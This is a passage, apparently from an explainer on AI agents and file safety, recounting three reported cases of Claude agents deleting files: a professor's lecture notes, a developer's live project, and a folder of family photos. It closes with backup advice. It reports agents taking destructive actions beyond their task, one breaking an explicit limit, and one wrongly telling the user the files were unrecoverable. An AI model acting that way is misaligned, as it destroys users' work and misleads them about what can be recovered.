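In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes. Claude instead deleted a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. He returned from lunch to a message from Claude admitting the deletion and saying that nobody could restore the files, PC Format's *Masz prawo być zły* (2026) reports. But Baude recovered them through Dropbox. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) credits Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach.

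The September case comes from one developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports the developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone, according to InternetUA's *Я щось зламав* (2026). But the test area contained 614 linked folders, which look like ordinary folders but point to files stored elsewhere. While clearing the test area, the agent followed the links and deleted the originals, along with about 7,300 files it was supposed to remove.

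Baude's case is more relevant to vague requests, because a short request to renumber pages leaves open which other files the agent may touch. The connection is still loose, since no sensible reading of "renumber the pages" includes deleting a syllabus, so asking what he meant would probably not have helped. The developer had stated the limit, but the agent misjudged where the files were and broke it. That agent also processed more than 400 files a second, which left almost no time to interrupt it.

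In a third case, Futurism reports, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov gave Claude Cowork a vaguer instruction, to "organize" his wife's desktop. The agent deleted a folder of family photos that its script had treated as a separate, empty folder. Davidov later reported that Apple's support staff helped him recover about 15 years of photos through iCloud, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*. The instruction left the agent free to rearrange the files, but it deleted the photos because it made an error in carrying out its own plan.

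Baude and Davidov could recover because they had backups. A synchronised folder alone is not enough, because a deletion on one computer can spread to the others. It helps to use a service that keeps earlier versions or deleted files where the agent can't remove them. Baude's experience is also a reason to check such a service before believing an agent that says a file is permanently gone.

The developer also had a version history in Git, a program that records successive versions of a project, but the agent could access the local history. InternetUA reports that the agent deleted the stored contents and left the index, so Git could still list thousands of file names but not restore the files. A current copy on a separate server, protected from the agent's account, would have survived. AgentRewind's checkpoints might not have helped, since they cover the workspace and the links led to files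 outside it.

The bookkeeper's firm should therefore keep its backup under an account the agent cannot use, and occasionally restore an invoice from it to check that it works.
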